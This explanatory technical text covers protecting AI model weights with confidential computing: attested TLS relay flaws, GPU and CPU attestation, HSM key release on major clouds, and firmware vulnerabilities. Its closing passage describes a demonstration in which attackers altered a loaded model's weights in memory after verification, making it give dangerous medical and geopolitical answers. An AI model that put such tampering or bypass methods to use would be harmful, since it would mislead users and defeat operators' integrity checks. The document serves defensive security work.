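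Sardar and colleagues checked this property for three secrets, from weakest to strongest: the Diffie-Hellman secret, the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the client's data afterwards. The table combines their slides with the results in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). The "early exporter" is a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message.

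| What the evidence covers | Where it was used | Strongest secret it is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | – | None |
| Early exporter | – | Diffie-Hellman secret |
| Server's public key | – | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | Diffie-Hellman secret |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design | None |
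| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard | Diffie-Hellman secret |

None of the seven bindings stopped relaying. Sardar and colleagues also designed an eighth, which ties the evidence to the handshake key but not to the data key. They doubt that evidence sent during the handshake can be tied to the data key without extra assumptions, because that key depends on handshake messages that come after the evidence.

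The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware. The consortium archived its prototype in July 2026, and the draft standard was withdrawn a day later. Another vendor, Privasys, moved to a different method in September. In a September version of their draft, Sardar and colleagues wrote that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. In Meta's white paper, updated in October, the evidence is still in the certificate that the server sends during the handshake.

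### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing the handshake first and attesting over the connection it creates. The CVM can then include a value derived from the final keys in its evidence. In the toy example, the CVM's evidence would be tied to 69 and the company would expect 20, so the check would fail.

One drawback of this approach is that the connection starts carrying data before attestation is complete, as Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina point out in *TLS and TEEs* on behalf of Cocos AI. The company's software therefore has to hold back secrets until the evidence passes. But a server that runs for months needs repeated attestation anyway, and Sardar and colleagues argue that a second mechanism inside the handshake only adds complexity. Trail of Bits had also recommended tying attestation to the handshake's full record of messages, and cited a draft standard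 that could do this.

### How widely the finding applies

Anyone on the network path can relay evidence that covers only a nonce. The main objection is that when the evidence also covers the server's public key, as in Cocos AI, the attacker has to obtain the matching private key, which should never leave the CVM. Miladinovic and colleagues write that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays there, but they accept that security shouldn't rest on this one assumption. They plan to adopt the eighth binding and look into attesting after the handshake. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would apparently have to steal it while the client was still waiting for an answer.

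An attacker could also get a private key in other ways. Some systems supply the key to the CVM from outside, so somebody else has a copy. Weak random numbers could make a key guessable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return poor random values while reporting success, but they don't show that it exposed any attested TLS product.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken, because the flaw is in one way of using attestation and the hardware and signed reports still work as intended. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, and recommends the approach Anjuna's product takes, which is to attest the TEE first, give it a secret if it passes, and use that secret to set up the connection. This removes the dependence on the TLS handshake, but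 the secret still has to reach the right TEE, which normally means encrypting it to a public key in the evidence. Anyone who stole the matching private key could read the secret, so the approach still relies on the assumption that troubled Cocos AI's developers.

*TLSLatch* is a prototype that keeps attestation inside the handshake. As *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains, its evidence covers the server's temporary Diffie-Hellman number, which is different from the public key in its certificate:

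b = H(server label, group, Y).

Y is the number the server sends, and the group is the set of public numbers in use. In the toy example, the CVM's evidence would cover 28, but the company received 22 from the attacker, so the check would fail. If the attacker passed on 28 instead, they couldn't work out the resulting secret. TLSLatch also checks that Y belongs to an active connection on the protected machine. This binding isn't one of the seven, although Sardar and colleagues argue more generally that evidence must include a shared secret to prevent relays. The dispute won't be settled until somebody analyses TLSLatch with the same formal tools.

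Sardar and colleagues also use severity scores to argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. Their flaw scored 7.5, while TEE.fail has no CVE entry. This comparison is poor evidence for their conclusion. TEE.fail has no score largely because Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, yet an attacker can use it to forge CPU reports. Attesting after the handshake wouldn't stop that attacker, because a forged report can contain the correct value for any connection.

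The model covers only TLS 1.3 connections in which the server proves its identity and the client does not. Sardar and colleagues make no claims about other arrangements.

### Binding the GPU with TDISP

TDISP, the intended replacement for staging buffers, would tie each GPU more closely to the CVM, because the operator couldn't substitute a GPU from another server without breaking the encrypted PCIe link.

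But this wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail. An attacker who can sign any CPU report can sign one that describes a TDISP link to eight genuine GPUs. The verifier would need evidence from the GPU about which CPU it is connected to in order to detect a borrowed report. A borrowed GPU's report would then identify the wrong CPU, unless the attacker also used the stolen key to impersonate the right one.

### Lists of approved CPUs

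A simpler remedy is to accept only particular CPUs. Each CPU's signing key has its own certificate, so the company could record the identities of the CPU and the eight GPUs in its rented server and reject all others. A key stolen from a different server would then be rejected. Recording which GPUs belong with which CPU would also catch most borrowed GPU reports.

Trail of Bits' audit led Meta to restrict which CPUs its system trusts. Meta publishes the identities of the authorised CPUs in a log that Cloudflare, a separate company, maintains. Meta could still approve a machine with a probe attached, but outsiders could see that it had added a machine.

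Participants in the internet standards work have asked how a customer is supposed to learn which identities are legitimate. If the operator supplies the list, a dishonest operator can include a compromised machine. An outside auditor would be better, but would have to inspect the servers and keep track of replacements. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsements that show which organisation a machine belongs to, across different makes of TEE. AMD's signing keys also change with the firmware version, so a list of certificates needs revising after each firmware update.

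None of this stops an operator from attaching a probe to an approved server. A list lets the customer identify the machine, but the customer still has to trust the people who can open its case. For the rented server, the company would need physical controls that the operator can't bypass unnoticed, such as cages, cameras and third-party inspections.

### Locating a chip by timing its answers

Customers may also want to know where a machine is. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are adding lists of approved CPUs and checks that their hardware is in a secure cloud facility.

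One way to check a location is to time the chip's answers. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and waits for the signed reply. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. It is probably closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than the signal allows. A radio link would be faster than fibre, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres. From a landmark in Singapore, even that would rule out mainland China.

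More landmarks narrow the area. Suppose two landmarks are 1,500 kilometres apart and measure round-trip times to the chip of 10 and 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the first and 800 of the second. Circles with these radii overlap by only 300 kilometres along the line between the landmarks.

A slow reply is harder to interpret because the chip might be far away or the network might just be busy. A verifier that treated every slow reply as a violation would wrongly flag honest owners.

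Round-trip timing can't distinguish a guarded data centre from an apartment across the street. Locating a chip to within 1 kilometre would require measuring the round trip to within 10 microseconds, which is less than the delay that confidential mode adds to a single GPU launch command. Timing therefore does little against an attacker who has a memory probe and is in the same city as the data centre.

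The test also locates whatever holds the signing key, which may not be the chip. An attacker who stole the key, as in TEE.fail, could have an ordinary computer next to the landmark answer for a server on another continent. It would be better to base the test on a GPU's own identity key, since TEE.fail borrowed a GPU's report without extracting its key.

In the United States, interest in locating chips comes mainly from efforts to stop AI chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification. Two months later, the government's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software that could estimate a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The software was to be available first on Blackwell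 chips. Installing it would be optional for customers, so a smuggler could leave it off.

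## Releasing model keys from a hardware security module

After the CPU and GPU evidence passes, the company has to get the model key into the confidential virtual machine (CVM). Until then, the company can protect the key with its hardware security module (HSM), which can generate and store keys. Programs ask the HSM to do things such as sign a hash or decrypt a few bytes. The HSM checks that the caller has permission, does the work inside its tamper-resistant case and returns only the result. Someone who breaks into a server with access to the HSM can misuse its keys until the company cuts off that access, but can't copy them.

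### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers usually compare HSMs by their level under FIPS 140-3, a standard from the US agency NIST. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below.

| Level | Physical protection | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts (software alone can qualify) | No login required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Login by role, such as "administrator" |
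| 3 | Circuits that erase secrets when someone opens the case | Login by individual |
| 4 | Tamper detection on all sides, protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Login with more than one factor |

Cloud providers mostly advertise Level 3. At that level, an unencrypted key can enter or leave the device only through a protected channel or in separate parts.

An accredited laboratory tests one version of the hardware and firmware, and the certificate applies only to that version. The certificate doesn't cover the customer's rules for using the keys, so a Level 3 HSM will release a model key to the wrong server if the customer's policy allows it.

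Vendors' wording about certification also needs careful reading. Microsoft puts an HSM chip of its own design, the Azure Integrated HSM, in its new servers. It describes the chips as "meeting" FIPS 140-3 Level 3 in its overview, but as "engineered to meet" it in the announcement, where it links the words "FIPS 140-3 Level 3" to NIST's list of modules still going through certification.

### Encrypting a terabyte and wrapping 32 bytes

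The company encrypts its weights with a random 256-bit data key, which is 32 bytes long. It can use AES-GCM, the same method that protects traffic between the CPU and GPU. AES-GCM numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter, which limits how much it can encrypt under one nonce:

(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 68,719,476,704 bytes,

or about 68.7 gigabytes. Since 1,000 / 68.7 ≈ 14.6, the company needs at least 15 segments, each with its own nonce. With 16 segments of 62.5 gigabytes, each of the eight GPUs would get exactly two.

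Much smaller segments would be more practical. The CVM shouldn't use any part of a segment until it has checked the authentication tag for the whole segment, so large segments take up a lot of memory. At 64 megabytes each, there would be 15,625 segments. Each needs 28 bytes for its nonce and tag, which would add less than half a megabyte to the file in total.

The company should also have each tag cover the segment's number and the model's version. Otherwise, the operator could swap two segments, or replace one with the same-numbered segment from an older version encrypted under the same key, and every tag would still be valid.

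The HSM then wraps (encrypts) the data key with another key that stays inside the HSM. With the standard AES method, the wrapped key is 40 bytes. The company can store it next to the encrypted weights, even on the operator's disks. If the company replaces the wrapping key, it only has to wrap the 32-byte data key again, not re-encrypt the terabyte of weights. Replacing the wrapping key doesn't help if somebody has already stolen the data key.

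The HSM could in principle decrypt the model too, but it would be slow. AWS's key service, for example, encrypts at most 4,096 bytes per request. A terabyte would take about 244 million requests, or nearly seven hours at 10,000 requests a second. A faster HSM would not make the weights much safer, because it would still have to send the decrypted weights to the rented server.

### From the HSM to the GPUs

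Attestation-gated release combines the HSM with the checks from earlier sections:

1. The CVM generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. The company's key service sends a nonce, and the CVM returns combined CPU and GPU evidence that also covers its public key.
3. The verifier checks the CPU and all eight GPUs.
4. The key service compares the result with the company's policy.
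5. If everything matches, the HSM unwraps the data key internally and encrypts it to the CVM's public key.
6. The CVM recovers the data key with its private key.
7. The CVM decrypts the weights one segment at a time, encrypts them again with the session keys and sends them to the GPUs.

Here is a toy version of steps 5 and 6. The HSM wraps a key by adding 19 to it, mod 33, so the data key 5 is stored as 24. The CVM has the toy RSA key pair from earlier, with public key (33, 3) and private key 7. The HSM unwraps the data key and encrypts it again:

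24 − 19 = 5, then 5³ mod 33 = 26.

The CVM receives 26 and computes

26⁷ mod 33 = 5.

The operator sees only 24 and 26. If the operator replaces the confidential virtual machine's (CVM's) public key with their own, the substituted key doesn't match the attestation evidence, and the key service doesn't release the model key.

The data key and the weights are in plaintext at these points:

| Place | Data key | Weights |
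|---|---|---|
| Company's own encryption machine | **Plaintext** while it encrypts the file | **Plaintext** |
| Operator's disks and network | Wrapped | Encrypted |
| HSM | **Plaintext** during wrapping and unwrapping | Never present |
| Connection from HSM to CVM | Encrypted to the CVM's public key | Never present |
| CVM | **Plaintext** to software in the CVM | **Plaintext**, a few segments at a time |
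| Staging buffer and PCIe | Never present | Encrypted with session keys |
| GPU | Never present | **Plaintext** while the model runs |

The CVM protects the data key much less than the HSM does. Microsoft acknowledges that once a key leaves the HSM for the customer's environment, its protection may fall below Level 3. A server doesn't erase its keys when someone opens the case to attach a memory probe, as in TEE.fail.

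The company can limit the exposure by having the CVM erase the data key after loading the weights. The CVM then has to pass attestation again to get the key after a restart, which the company would probably want anyway.

In step 4, ordinary software usually evaluates the policy, and the HSM performs whatever operation that software is authorised to request. An attacker who took over the key service could therefore skip attestation without breaking into the HSM. Microsoft says Azure's Managed HSM reduces this risk by handling requests in a trusted execution environment based on Intel's SGX.

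### Azure's secure key release

On Azure, the company creates an RSA or elliptic-curve key in an HSM, marks it exportable and attaches a release policy. The CVM sends its evidence to Microsoft's attestation service and gets back a signed token. According to Microsoft, Azure then checks the token against the policy, takes the first suitable public key in the token and encrypts the HSM key to that public key.

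The HSM key itself therefore leaves the HSM. If the company had wrapped the data keys of ten models with one RSA key, a CVM that obtained the RSA key could unwrap all ten. A separate RSA key for each model would be safer.

Microsoft's sample policy requires only that the CVM runs on a genuine AMD SEV-SNP processor and complies with Azure's rules for CVMs. Many machines rented by other customers also meet both conditions. A separate permission limits the release to one machine's identity, but the sample doesn't check what software the company's administrators have installed on that machine. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a stricter policy for containers, which requires a hash of the configuration that determines which containers may start.

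Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a policy can set a minimum version. The guide with the sample policy says only "equals" comparisons currently work, but one of the examples requires a security version "greater" than 1. If only "equals" works, a company using the policy has to edit it for every update, and each edit could introduce a mistake.

The token is valid for eight hours, so a CVM that gets one at 9 a.m. might still be able to use it until 5 p.m., even if Intel or AMD revokes its certificate at noon. But a thief who copies only the token can't read the HSM's response, because the HSM encrypts it to the CVM's public key.

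None of Microsoft's sample policies requires evidence from a GPU, but Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* allows tokens from other attestation servers if they have the expected structure. The company could run its own verifier to check all eight GPUs and have Azure accept only that verifier's tokens. It would then have to protect the verifier's signing key as carefully as the model key, since anyone with the signing key could approve any machine.

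Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are also working on a shared format for attestation results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single token that covers the CPU, the virtual machine and its GPUs, and includes a temporary public key for delivering secrets. The token also records whether the verifier could prove that all the parts belong together. The relying party should release secrets only if every part passes and the verifier has proved that they belong together.

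The proposal doesn't yet suit the rented server, because it assumes that GPUs never share confidential data over NVLink. The company's model is too large for one GPU, so the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results. The May 2026 version was also only a draft, due to expire on 22 November.

The draft's sample token shows why the company should check more than the overall status. That status is "affirming", yet the token lists the Intel platform as "OutOfDate" and names two security advisories. A policy that checked only the overall status would release the model key to this server. The token is a made-up example, so it doesn't show that a real verifier would return "affirming" for such a platform.

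### Keeping the key in a chip on the server

Azure's Integrated HSM might seem to solve the problem of keys leaving the HSM, because it is in the same server as the virtual machine. It can perform AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, and Microsoft writes that keys never appear in host or virtual machine memory, even during use.

For now, the company can't use the feature for this. Microsoft limits it to Windows and the Trusted Launch security type, and explicitly excludes confidential virtual machines, in the same overview that describes the chips as meeting Level 3. Its announcements, however, present support for confidential computing as part of the design. The supported machines are also general-purpose and memory-heavy models, not GPU servers.

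Even with wider support, the chip would protect only the key. The decrypted weights would still have to go to the CVM or the GPU. The chip also loses its keys when the virtual machine restarts, so the company would still need a central HSM and a release policy to supply them again.

### AWS and Google Cloud

In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for its ordinary virtual machines, including those with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). The company builds a disk image and records its reference measurements. When the machine starts, NitroTPM, a virtual TPM, signs a document containing the actual measurements and a public key supplied by the software. According to *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the key service, KMS, compares the measurements with the key's policy and encrypts its reply to that public key.

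This is close to the seven steps above. KMS can unwrap the data key and return it while the wrapping key stays in the service, so a compromised machine gets the key to only one of the company's models.

The measurements cover the software in the image, which can include the GPU driver, but they don't cover the GPU's firmware. A machine with altered GPU firmware could therefore meet the KMS policy, unless software in the measured image checks the GPU before it requests the key.

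The company also has to choose which TPM registers to require. AWS recommends registers 4 and 12 for a standard boot, or register 7 with Secure Boot. As in TPM sealing, register 7 needs fewer policy updates, but registers 4 and 12 are stricter.

Google's equivalent is Confidential Space, a locked-down system image that runs a container in a CVM. Google's verifier issues a token that Google Cloud's access-control and secret-storage services accept as proof. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists what a policy can require, such as a specific container hash, an image that Google still supports and an NVIDIA GPU in full confidential mode.

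Google is the only one of the three with built-in GPU conditions, but they cover a single H100, so the company couldn't use them for eight B200s. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the confidential-mode claim "attests to the GPU driver only, not the entire GPU device". The token separately gives the GPU's identifier and VBIOS version. The company should also set a condition on the VBIOS version, because both of Google's example versions are below NVIDIA's minimum for confidential mode.

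| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for release | Token from Microsoft's attestation service, or another server with compatible tokens | NitroTPM or Nitro Enclave document | Confidential Space token |
| GPU conditions | None in Microsoft's samples, possible through another verifier | None for GPU firmware | One H100 |
| Who can change the rules | Anyone allowed to update the key, unless the policy is immutable | Anyone the key policy allows, by default the owning account | Administrators of the project that controls access to the key |

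Turning on Azure's "immutable" setting, which is "false" in Microsoft's sample response, permanently fixes a key's release policy. This prevents an administrator from weakening the policy, but the company needs a new key whenever the policy has to change.

On AWS, the default is riskier. If the company creates a key without a policy, AWS adds one that gives the owning account full access, including the right to decrypt without attestation. The company could add a careful attestation rule and still leave the account able to decrypt without attestation. AWS suggests excluding decryption from the account's general permissions.

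All three services have another problem if the company doesn't trust the cloud provider, because the provider runs the server, the verifier and the HSM. With Azure's Managed HSM, the customer holds the keys needed to recover the HSM's contents, and Microsoft can't decrypt those contents without a quorum of the keys. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* also describes how to prove that a key was generated inside the HSM. But if the company marks a key exportable and trusts Microsoft's verifier, a false token from that verifier could still release the key.

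The company could avoid this by keeping the HSM on its own premises or with a different provider, but it would have to do more of the work itself. For example, AWS tells customers to write their own validation software if they want a third-party service to check AWS attestation documents.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation-gated release to protect users' requests instead of model weights. Its Private Cloud Compute servers run AI requests that are too large for a phone or computer. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires that nobody except the user can see the user's data, "not even Apple staff", and that the servers keep none of it after they respond.

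The user's device acts as the key service. According to Apple text reproduced on a ComputerBase forum, the device encrypts the request with a key and wraps that key only for servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log. The servers' code-signing rules block software from outside the release, so the measurements should cover everything that runs. Apple also gives researchers tools and images to run a version of the server software on a Mac.

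The log exists because users can't choose or test the software themselves. Apple could still approve a version that leaks their data, but it would have to publish a record of that version before any phone would send data to it. A researcher who examined that version might then find the leak, although that could take a while.

Private Cloud Compute started on servers with Apple's own chips. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. According to *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud* (Richmond, 2026), Apple's most advanced cloud model, FM Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple is therefore in a similar position to the company with the rented server. The public log also becomes somewhat less informative, because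 researchers can't inspect NVIDIA's proprietary GPU firmware as they can published server software.

Apple also hires Ernst & Young to audit its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. The *Independent Service Auditor’s Assurance Report* (2026) covers May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit can examine how staff set up and enrol machines, which the software log can't show. But it assesses procedures over a year, while a phone can check a server's measurements before each request.

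### A key broker for licensed models

Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing for AI models, has a design closer to the example of the encrypted terabyte. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a developer that wants to license an expensive model to a customer without letting the customer copy it. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key and a policy to a key broker, which runs in its own CVM. The customer can store the encrypted weights anywhere. The broker releases the key only to an approved program in a CVM, and the weights are then in plaintext in that CVM's memory.

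The company runs customers' software with Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, and several groups of containers can share one CVM. The CPU's launch measurement covers the CVM's original software but not the containers that start later. If the broker checked only that measurement, any program in the CVM could get the key to any model there.

The broker can't rely on Kubernetes' central control software to identify the program making the request, because that software is outside the protected area and could give a false answer. Confidential AI therefore had to establish an identity for each workload inside the CVM and bind it to the attestation evidence. The identity includes the program's settings as well as its code, so the same program started with different arguments gets the encrypted weights but not the key to decrypt them.

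Protecting the weights in this way doesn't require a public log, because the developer chooses the approved program. People who send prompts to the model might learn the program's hash from an attestation report, but they can't tell from the hash whether the program keeps their prompts. To check that, they would need something like Apple's log, with software that they or an independent researcher can examine.

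### Keys that sign firmware

Vendors can also use HSMs to protect the private keys that sign firmware and drivers. The build system hashes a new release, and the HSM signs the hash without revealing the private key. Because the HSM receives only the hash, it handles as little data as it does with a wrapped model key, regardless of the release's size.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign malicious software for as long as devices accept the key. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked internal files, including two certificates for signing Windows drivers and their private keys. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it made an exception for older certificates to keep old hardware working. Other attackers soon used them to sign malware, including tools that steal passwords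 and give remote access to a computer.

If those private keys had existed only inside an HSM, the thieves could not have copied them along with the other files. The leaked certificates were for Windows drivers, and there is no public evidence that the thieves got the keys that sign GPU firmware. Those keys would have been far more damaging, because an operator could have used them to sign altered firmware that would pass a GPU's secure boot checks.

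If one employee's account can request a production signature, an attacker who takes over that account can have the HSM sign malicious firmware without stealing the key. A vendor can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each production signature, keeping the production HSM separate from the one for test builds, and logging every hash the production HSM signs. The log also lets the vendor find and revoke a malicious release later. If an attacker steals the key itself, the vendor can't tell how many files the attacker has signed.

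A vendor's HSM can also protect the upper keys in a GPU's certificate chain, but not the attestation key, which stays in the GPU.

### What RAND and AI companies recommend

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Besides confidential computing, it recommends that AI companies keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access and harden the interfaces through which someone could extract the weights.

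In a post on secure infrastructure the same year, OpenAI went further on hardware, calling for GPUs with their own cryptographic identities so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular GPUs and keep them encrypted until they were loaded onto those GPUs. This would remove the weights from the CVM's row in the table of plaintext locations above. Today's NVIDIA GPUs already have identity keys, but the weights still pass through the CVM in plaintext.

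Anthropic's design with Pattern Labs includes an attested key service. In May 2025, when it activated stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic also described controls that don't depend on special hardware, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Combining these controls with the key service is sensible, because hardware protection of the key does little against a person or program that is allowed to use it.

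### Administrators, mistakes and leaks

The administrators who control the release policy can often get the key without attacking any hardware. One of them could add the hash of a program that copies the weights to the policy, start that program in a genuine CVM and receive the key. Attestation would succeed because the program's measurement matches the altered policy. An immutable policy prevents this, as does a rule that two people from different teams must approve each change. Both make emergencies harder to handle. If the company needs to patch a serious flaw at night and can't reach the second approver, the model may have to stay offline until morning.

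Policy mistakes can have the same effect without a dishonest administrator. In a review of Google's Confidential Space, NCC Group (2025) warned that a customer might leave out the check for a supported production image. Without that check, a program running on the debug version of Confidential Space could access the customer's AWS resources. Google's documentation included the check, but NCC Group thought readers might not realise how important it was.

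Another easy mistake is to approve a container's hash without checking its settings. If the company's serving program had a setting for saving debug files to an outside address, an operator might turn it on without changing the hash. Google lets a policy check whether the operator has changed the container's command or its environment variables, which are settings passed to a program at startup.

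A strict policy can also lock the company out. From 1 April 2027, Google will remove the "STABLE" label from Confidential Space images after about six months of support. A policy that requires the label will then refuse to release the key to a server that still runs an older image. This is good for security, but it can prevent the company's service from restarting.

Approved software can also leak the model by accident. A serving program might write part of its memory to an unencrypted log after a crash, or have a bug that lets a prompt run code inside the CVM. Attestation would not reveal either problem, because it would still show the software that the company approved.

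Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps in this case. At 100 megabytes a second, the full terabyte could leave the server in less than three hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

The limit does not protect the data key, though. The operator already stores the encrypted weights, so an attacker working with the operator needs only the 32-byte key, which fits in one line of a log. The company should therefore use a small, separate program to decrypt the weights and erase the data key before the CVM accepts its first prompt.

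## Compromises that secure boot and attestation miss

Before the rented server answers its first prompt, the company checks the CPU and all eight GPUs, releases the model key and loads the weights. An attacker could still change the model's answers or steal the weights without making any of the checks fail. The attacker may exploit a bug in the check itself or in the approved firmware, use a part of the server that nobody measures, or change something after the measurement.

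### When the check has a bug

In September 2025 the security firm Binarly disclosed two flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, in Supermicro's firmware for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Either flaw let someone with administrator access to the BMC install altered firmware that passed the signature check. CVE-2025-7937 bypassed Supermicro's January 2025 fix for a similar flaw.

To check a signature, the updating software has to hash the right parts of the firmware image. On the affected boards, it read the locations of those parts from a table inside the image, and an attacker could make it use a different table. The attacker could put both genuine and altered code in the image, with a table that pointed to the genuine copy. The signature check would pass and the software would accept the image, but the BMC would run the altered code.

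Secure boot can't detect this because it depends on the faulty check. Attestation would detect it only if a separate component hashed the code that the BMC actually runs. A measurement that relied on the same table would also give 52. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, has a better design in this respect because the vendor's signature covers the table of contents as well as the code.

Host firmware has had similar mistakes. BugsToday's *Secure Boot Can Be Bypassed From UEFI Shell* (2026) describes a flaw in firmware from AMI, Insyde and Cisco. The coordination centre CERT/CC published the flaw on 8 September. The firmware contains UEFI Shell, a diagnostic program that can change memory directly. When Secure Boot is on, the firmware should remove the shell from the list of programs it can start, but some versions did not remove duplicate entries. An attacker who could edit the list could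 therefore start the shell and run unauthorised code before the operating system loaded.

Firmware normally records its boot entries in the trusted platform module (TPM), so a strict verifier could detect an extra one. The TPM record would not include any changes the shell then made in memory.

### Genuine firmware with exploitable flaws

Firmware can have a valid signature and a matching measurement and still contain bugs. In June 2025, NVIDIA's security researchers reported 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's BMC firmware, which many server makers use, and nine working exploits for them. The researchers worked from a firmware image, without source code.

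One flaw was in how the BMC checked user names. It compared the name it received with a real one and stopped at the first wrong character, so it took slightly longer to reject a better guess. There are

26⁸ ≈ 209 billion

possible names of eight lower-case letters. An attacker who can tell from the timing when each letter is right needs at most

26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

With a valid username, the researchers could use a weakness known since 2013 to obtain a hash of that user's password, then try common passwords against the hash on their own computer. Another flaw let them run code on the BMC without logging in. Exploiting it was easier because the firmware lacked standard defences, such as placing code at unpredictable memory addresses.

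The researchers switched off the host's Secure Boot by using the BMC to write to the flash chip that stores the host firmware's settings.

Secure boot on the BMC would have accepted this firmware because it was genuine. The BMC's attestation report would also have contained the expected hash, since running an exploit in memory doesn't change the stored firmware. But host attestation could catch the next step, because TPM register 7 would show that Secure Boot was off.

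Attackers have used flaws of this kind. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2024-54085, another flaw in AMI's BMC firmware, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

In early 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in its eight-GPU Hopper boards. The more serious one, described earlier, was in the board's management controller. The other, in the GPU's VBIOS, let a customer with access to a GPU stop it from working, so the operator was the more likely victim.

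Attestation deals with the second flaw much better than the first. The GPU's report contains its VBIOS version, so a verifier can require a patched version, but the report doesn't appear to include a measurement of the management controller.

A verifier can also catch old boot loaders that still have valid signatures. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes 11 Microsoft-signed versions of shim, the usual first boot loader on Linux, with flaws up to a decade old. Secure Boot lets them run unless their hashes are on the machine's deny list. A verifier that compares TPM register 4 with a short list of approved boot loaders would reject them, though one that checks only register 7 might not.

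This only works for flaws that somebody has found. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a bug in EDK II, the open-source code behind most makers' UEFI firmware. The bug, CVE-2026-97631, is in the part that loads an operating system over the network, which data centres often use to set up many servers at once. An attacker who can reach the machine during that step can send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed-size area of memory. This always crashes the machine, and an attacker who knows the exact firmware build can also run code.

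Google's researchers wrote an exploit that repaired the damaged memory and then disabled the firmware's signature checks. The machine started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. Measured boot might not have helped either, because code running at that point could send the TPM the hash of the approved boot loader and then start a different one.

The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Google's Gemini models found it in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September. The advisory came out on 22 October, with a severity of 9.5 out of 10. Until then, a verifier would have had no reason to reject the vulnerable firmware, and a machine could have passed attestation by matching a vulnerable version. Even after the advisory, server makers still had to add the fix to their own firmware, one server model at a time. The bug may have gone unnoticed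 partly because the package containing it had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

The company's confidential virtual machine (CVM) limits the damage from all these host flaws, since an attacker who takes over the host firmware doesn't automatically get the weights. But a CVM has its own virtual firmware, often built from EDK II, and if it boots over the network, the operator controls that network. The company should use an image that never boots over the network and treat a flaw in EDK II as a possible flaw in its own CVM.

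### An attack on a running model

On 29 October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration, done in partnership with NVIDIA, of an attack through parts of a server that a model's owner usually doesn't check. The aim was to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*).

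*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes how researchers remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA platform. In one result, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Such an attack could take less than a minute, and people using the model would have no sign of it.

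According to Eclypsium, checking the hash of a weights file before loading it verifies the file but not the copy in memory that produces the answers. In a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium warns that a sufficiently privileged component can change the loaded weights, the system prompt or other working data "after the normal verification steps have completed".

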